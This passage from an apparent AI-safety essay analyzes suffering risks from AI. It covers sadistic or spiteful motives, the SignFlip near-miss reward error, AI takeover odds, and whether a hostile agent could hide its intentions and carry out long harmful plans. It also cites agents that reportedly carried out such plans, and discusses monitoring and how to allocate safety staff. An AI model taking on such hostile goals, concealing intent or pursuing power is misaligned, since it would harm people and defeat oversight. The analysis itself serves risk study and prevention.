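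Baumann traces agential s-risks to sadism, hatred of other groups and the wish to punish wrongdoers. He also traces them to escalating conflicts in which one side tries to make the other give in by threatening the worst outcome it can think of. Suffering created to carry out such a threat may be purely instrumental, so agential s-risk and expressive harm only partly overlap. He offers these scenarios as informed guesses and warns that a vivid example can seem more representative than it is.

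An AI system could acquire such motives through imitation or competition, but a motive alone would not be enough to cause harm on a very large scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* describes a system with enough power to stop anyone from interfering and the ability to fix its goals in place for a very long time. Most scenarios also involve digital minds that can suffer, and philosophers disagree about whether such minds are possible.

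An AI system would therefore have to gain power before it could cause suffering on this scale. If the chance of an AI takeover were 5 percent, and one in 100 of the systems that might take over wanted people to suffer, the chance of both would be one in 2,000. Both numbers are invented, but because the two chances multiply, preventing takeovers also reduces this risk.

The possible scale of the harm also depends on the exact motive. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* defines sadism as wanting there to be more suffering, at least in some contexts, and distinguishes it from spite, which doesn't require the victim to feel anything. Killing everyone would satisfy many kinds of spite, but a sadistic system would have a reason to keep its victims alive so that they can suffer.

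### Values that are almost right

A system might also come to pursue suffering because its developers nearly succeeded in giving it good values, which researchers call a near miss. A system whose goals are far from human values will probably be indifferent to suffering. But one that has learned in detail what people value also represents what they dread, and a small error could make it pursue that instead.

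An essay on the website Reducing Suffering gives two examples. In SignFlip, an AI system is instructed to maximise *V*, a perfect formula for everything people value. A cosmic ray or a programmer's mistake reverses the sign, so the system maximises −*V* and pursues the worst possible world by human standards. The more accurate the formula, the worse the result. In MisconfiguredMinds, the system tries to fill the universe with happy creatures but gets happiness slightly wrong, and the creatures suffer from severe mental illness. The system in SignFlip aims at suffering, whereas the suffering in MisconfiguredMinds is a side effect and, according to the essay, would probably be far less intense.

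People make similar errors. In 2016 hackers sent a fake security warning to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. A colleague, Charles Delavan, meant to call the email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", which led an aide to give the hackers access. A reply of gibberish would have done no harm. The Center's AI example is GPT-2's reversed reward.

Alignment research, the work of giving AI systems the goals people intend, could therefore raise the risk of a near miss before lowering it. The risk is close to zero with no such research, because developers aren't aiming anywhere near human values, and it is zero with perfect research. It must peak somewhere in between, and nobody knows which side of the peak developers are on now. The Center gives this as one reason to doubt that more alignment work would reliably reduce s-risks.

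The essay also makes a rough calculation. Suppose the future will contain a millionth of the suffering it could. Concern for suffering can then remove at most that millionth, while SignFlip would add almost all the rest. Teaching a system to care about suffering would therefore do more harm than good if the chance of SignFlip were above one in a million. The essay calls this simplistic and doesn't endorse the conclusion. It also notes that an indifferent system might run simulations full of agony because they were useful, while a system with nearly right values might refuse.

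SignFlip also depends on a single formula with a single sign, and a language model's values aren't stored that way. Smaller reversals are possible. If a developer meant to subtract a model's "evil" vector but added it by mistake, the model would become worse, and a more accurate vector would do more damage. Tests should catch an error this blatant, though. The near miss is a good reason to have independent teams check the sign of every reward, but a weak reason to do less alignment research, because that research also makes takeovers less likely.

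### Whether a hostile system could keep to a plan

Outbursts tend to be brief, easy to see and badly planned, which is the best reason to expect the harm to stay small. Gemini's hostility lasted one message. Long plans also fail easily. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of losing track at each step, it will finish a 100-step plan 37 percent of the time and a 1,000-step plan about once in 23,000 attempts.

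Hägele and colleagues expect lapses like these. They argue that random errors build up over a long task unless something corrects them, and that many actions in the real world can't be undone. In one experiment they trained networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their consistent errors shrank faster than their random ones. The larger networks seemed to have learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

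Several critics think the study can't support its conclusions about dangerous AI. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence measures only the share of a model's error that is random, so a superb planner whose few mistakes are random would score as highly incoherent, while a rock, which always does the same thing, would score as perfectly coherent. It adds that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that something unrelated to the models could have produced the same results. One of the study's researchers agreed with some of the first critique and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the measure.

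For anyone worried about malice, the study's main gap is that it compared separate attempts at the same task. It didn't examine whether errors are consistent within a single run, as the researcher acknowledged. If an agent turns hostile in one run out of 1,000, almost all of its error counts as variance, even though it might pursue its victim methodically for a month in that run.

Hägele and colleagues also identify a case where greater capability makes consistent harm more likely. They divide bias into two parts, the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. Making a model more capable should reduce the first part, along with the variance, but can't reduce the second. If a reward happened to favour cruelty, a more capable model would be more reliably cruel.

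A system that wanted to harm people as an end in itself, and had the patience to plan, could wait, hide its intentions and correct its own mistakes, so the usual reassurances would not apply. If it had a 0.1 percent chance of a lapse at each step, it would finish a 1,000-step plan 37 percent of the time. If that chance were 1 percent, a million copies that each tried once would still complete about 43 plans, although the failed attempts would probably alert people long before that.

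The known outbursts have probably stayed small because the hostility didn't last or the system had access to little. Inability to plan is becoming a poor explanation, since Hacker-Opus and OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face both carried out long harmful plans when they had something to gain.

### What mass killing requires

Human atrocities also suggest that rage alone rarely does the greatest damage. Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, reports that between 80 million and 200 million people have died in mass killings since 1900. He disputes the popular explanation that madness or collective fury is to blame, because these campaigns last for months or years and need the cooperation of a large part of society, which people in a blind rage couldn't sustain. Secret police forces and armies sometimes work hard to keep out sadists and recruits who can't control their hatred.

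In his view, the killing depends mostly on familiar ideas about security, taken to extremes. Leaders portray civilians as dangerous and guilty, and killing them as a duty that will bring future safety. The results can be disastrous even for the killers. For example, the Guatemalan army's massacres of Maya communities drove many survivors to join the guerrillas it was fighting.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives hatred a larger role. It blames fanaticism, a combination of absolute certainty, hatred of an enemy group and willingness to use any means, and finds that it was a major driver of eight of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800. A commenter objects that the Mongols killed on a huge scale mainly because they could, and that the real danger is an imbalance of power. The reply in the essay's defense is that the values of whoever holds the power matter most. Even in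 the essay's account, though, hatred does little harm without a willingness to use violence.

An AI agent prone to outbursts resembles the recruit the secret police would reject. But organising people takes effort that organising AI agents may not. A regime has to recruit and persuade its killers, and Leader Maynard notes that even soldiers in battle often struggle to fire at the enemy. A developer who deploys a thousand copies of a hostile model has a thousand agents with the same disposition without recruiting any. Copying a model reproduces a reluctance to hurt people just as easily, so getting that reluctance right is especially valuable.

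Of 116 atrocities since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, the ten worst account for 68 percent of the 266 million deaths. An estimate of the total based on typical cases would be far too low. If harm from AI has a similar pattern, counting incidents of chatbot rudeness will reveal little about the worst case. Developers should also watch for the conditions that would make the worst case possible, such as wide access, lasting memory and shared triggers.

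### How to divide the effort

Some researchers think that deliberate cruelty by AI deserves much more attention. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that s-risks in general are about as severe and as probable as human extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) says they are rarely discussed and often underestimated. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* makes a similar criticism of policy.

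Others think the threat is minor. In *S-risks*, 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction, but adds that the odds are hard to judge because fewer than 50 people were working on the problem. The Center's own guide agrees that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* concludes that it is very unlikely by default that any agent would create suffering on such a scale out of sadism. It also warns that research on the subject could spread the ideas it is meant to prevent.

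Part of this disagreement is moral. An outcome that is 1,000 times less likely than extinction deserves equal weight only if it is considered 1,000 times worse. People who prioritize preventing suffering may consider it that much worse, but others won't. A threat model should therefore estimate the three levels separately, so that a guess about the distant future doesn't overwhelm what is known about present victims.

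The choice is easier in practice, because much of the work helps with both threats. Limits on access, reliable shutdown and monitoring restrain a system whatever its goals. *A Case for Model Persona Research* argues that preventing malicious personas probably reduces the risks of both extinction and vast suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk used to concentrate on suffering that results from conflict between AI systems. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* extends that work to spite, sadism and punitiveness outside conflict. If an AI system ends up with the wrong goals, the Center would prefer it to be indifferent rather than malicious.

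A developer of the most capable models with 20 people to assign might put 12 on safeguards that work against any motive, six on power-seeking and two on hostility that serves no further goal. These numbers are a judgement. Power-seeking gets more people than hostility because it is more likely to lead to catastrophe. Hostility gets some because few people have looked for it, and two could begin measuring how often it occurs. A company that uses AI agents but doesn't develop them should put more effort into hostility than power-seeking, because it can do little about a takeover but can check what its agents write to people who have annoyed them.

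Several findings would justify moving people towards hostility:

- A system meets the standard for spite, by paying to hurt someone when it has nothing to gain.
- An agent keeps up a hostile plan after its operators clear the conversation that started it, for example by using saved notes.
- Models from different developers turn hostile in response to the same provocations.
- Unprovoked or pointless cruelty becomes more common as models become more capable.

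Other findings would justify moving them back. The most useful would be that a monitor which had caught planted examples found almost no pointless hostility in tens of millions of real conversations. Another would be evidence that reinforcement learning makes personas irrelevant. *A Case for Model Persona Research* concedes that this could happen. A perfectly rational system's behaviour would follow from its goals and beliefs, and strong training pressure might produce the same tendencies whatever persona a model started with. In that case, a developer should move people from studying personas to checking which behaviours the rewards favour.
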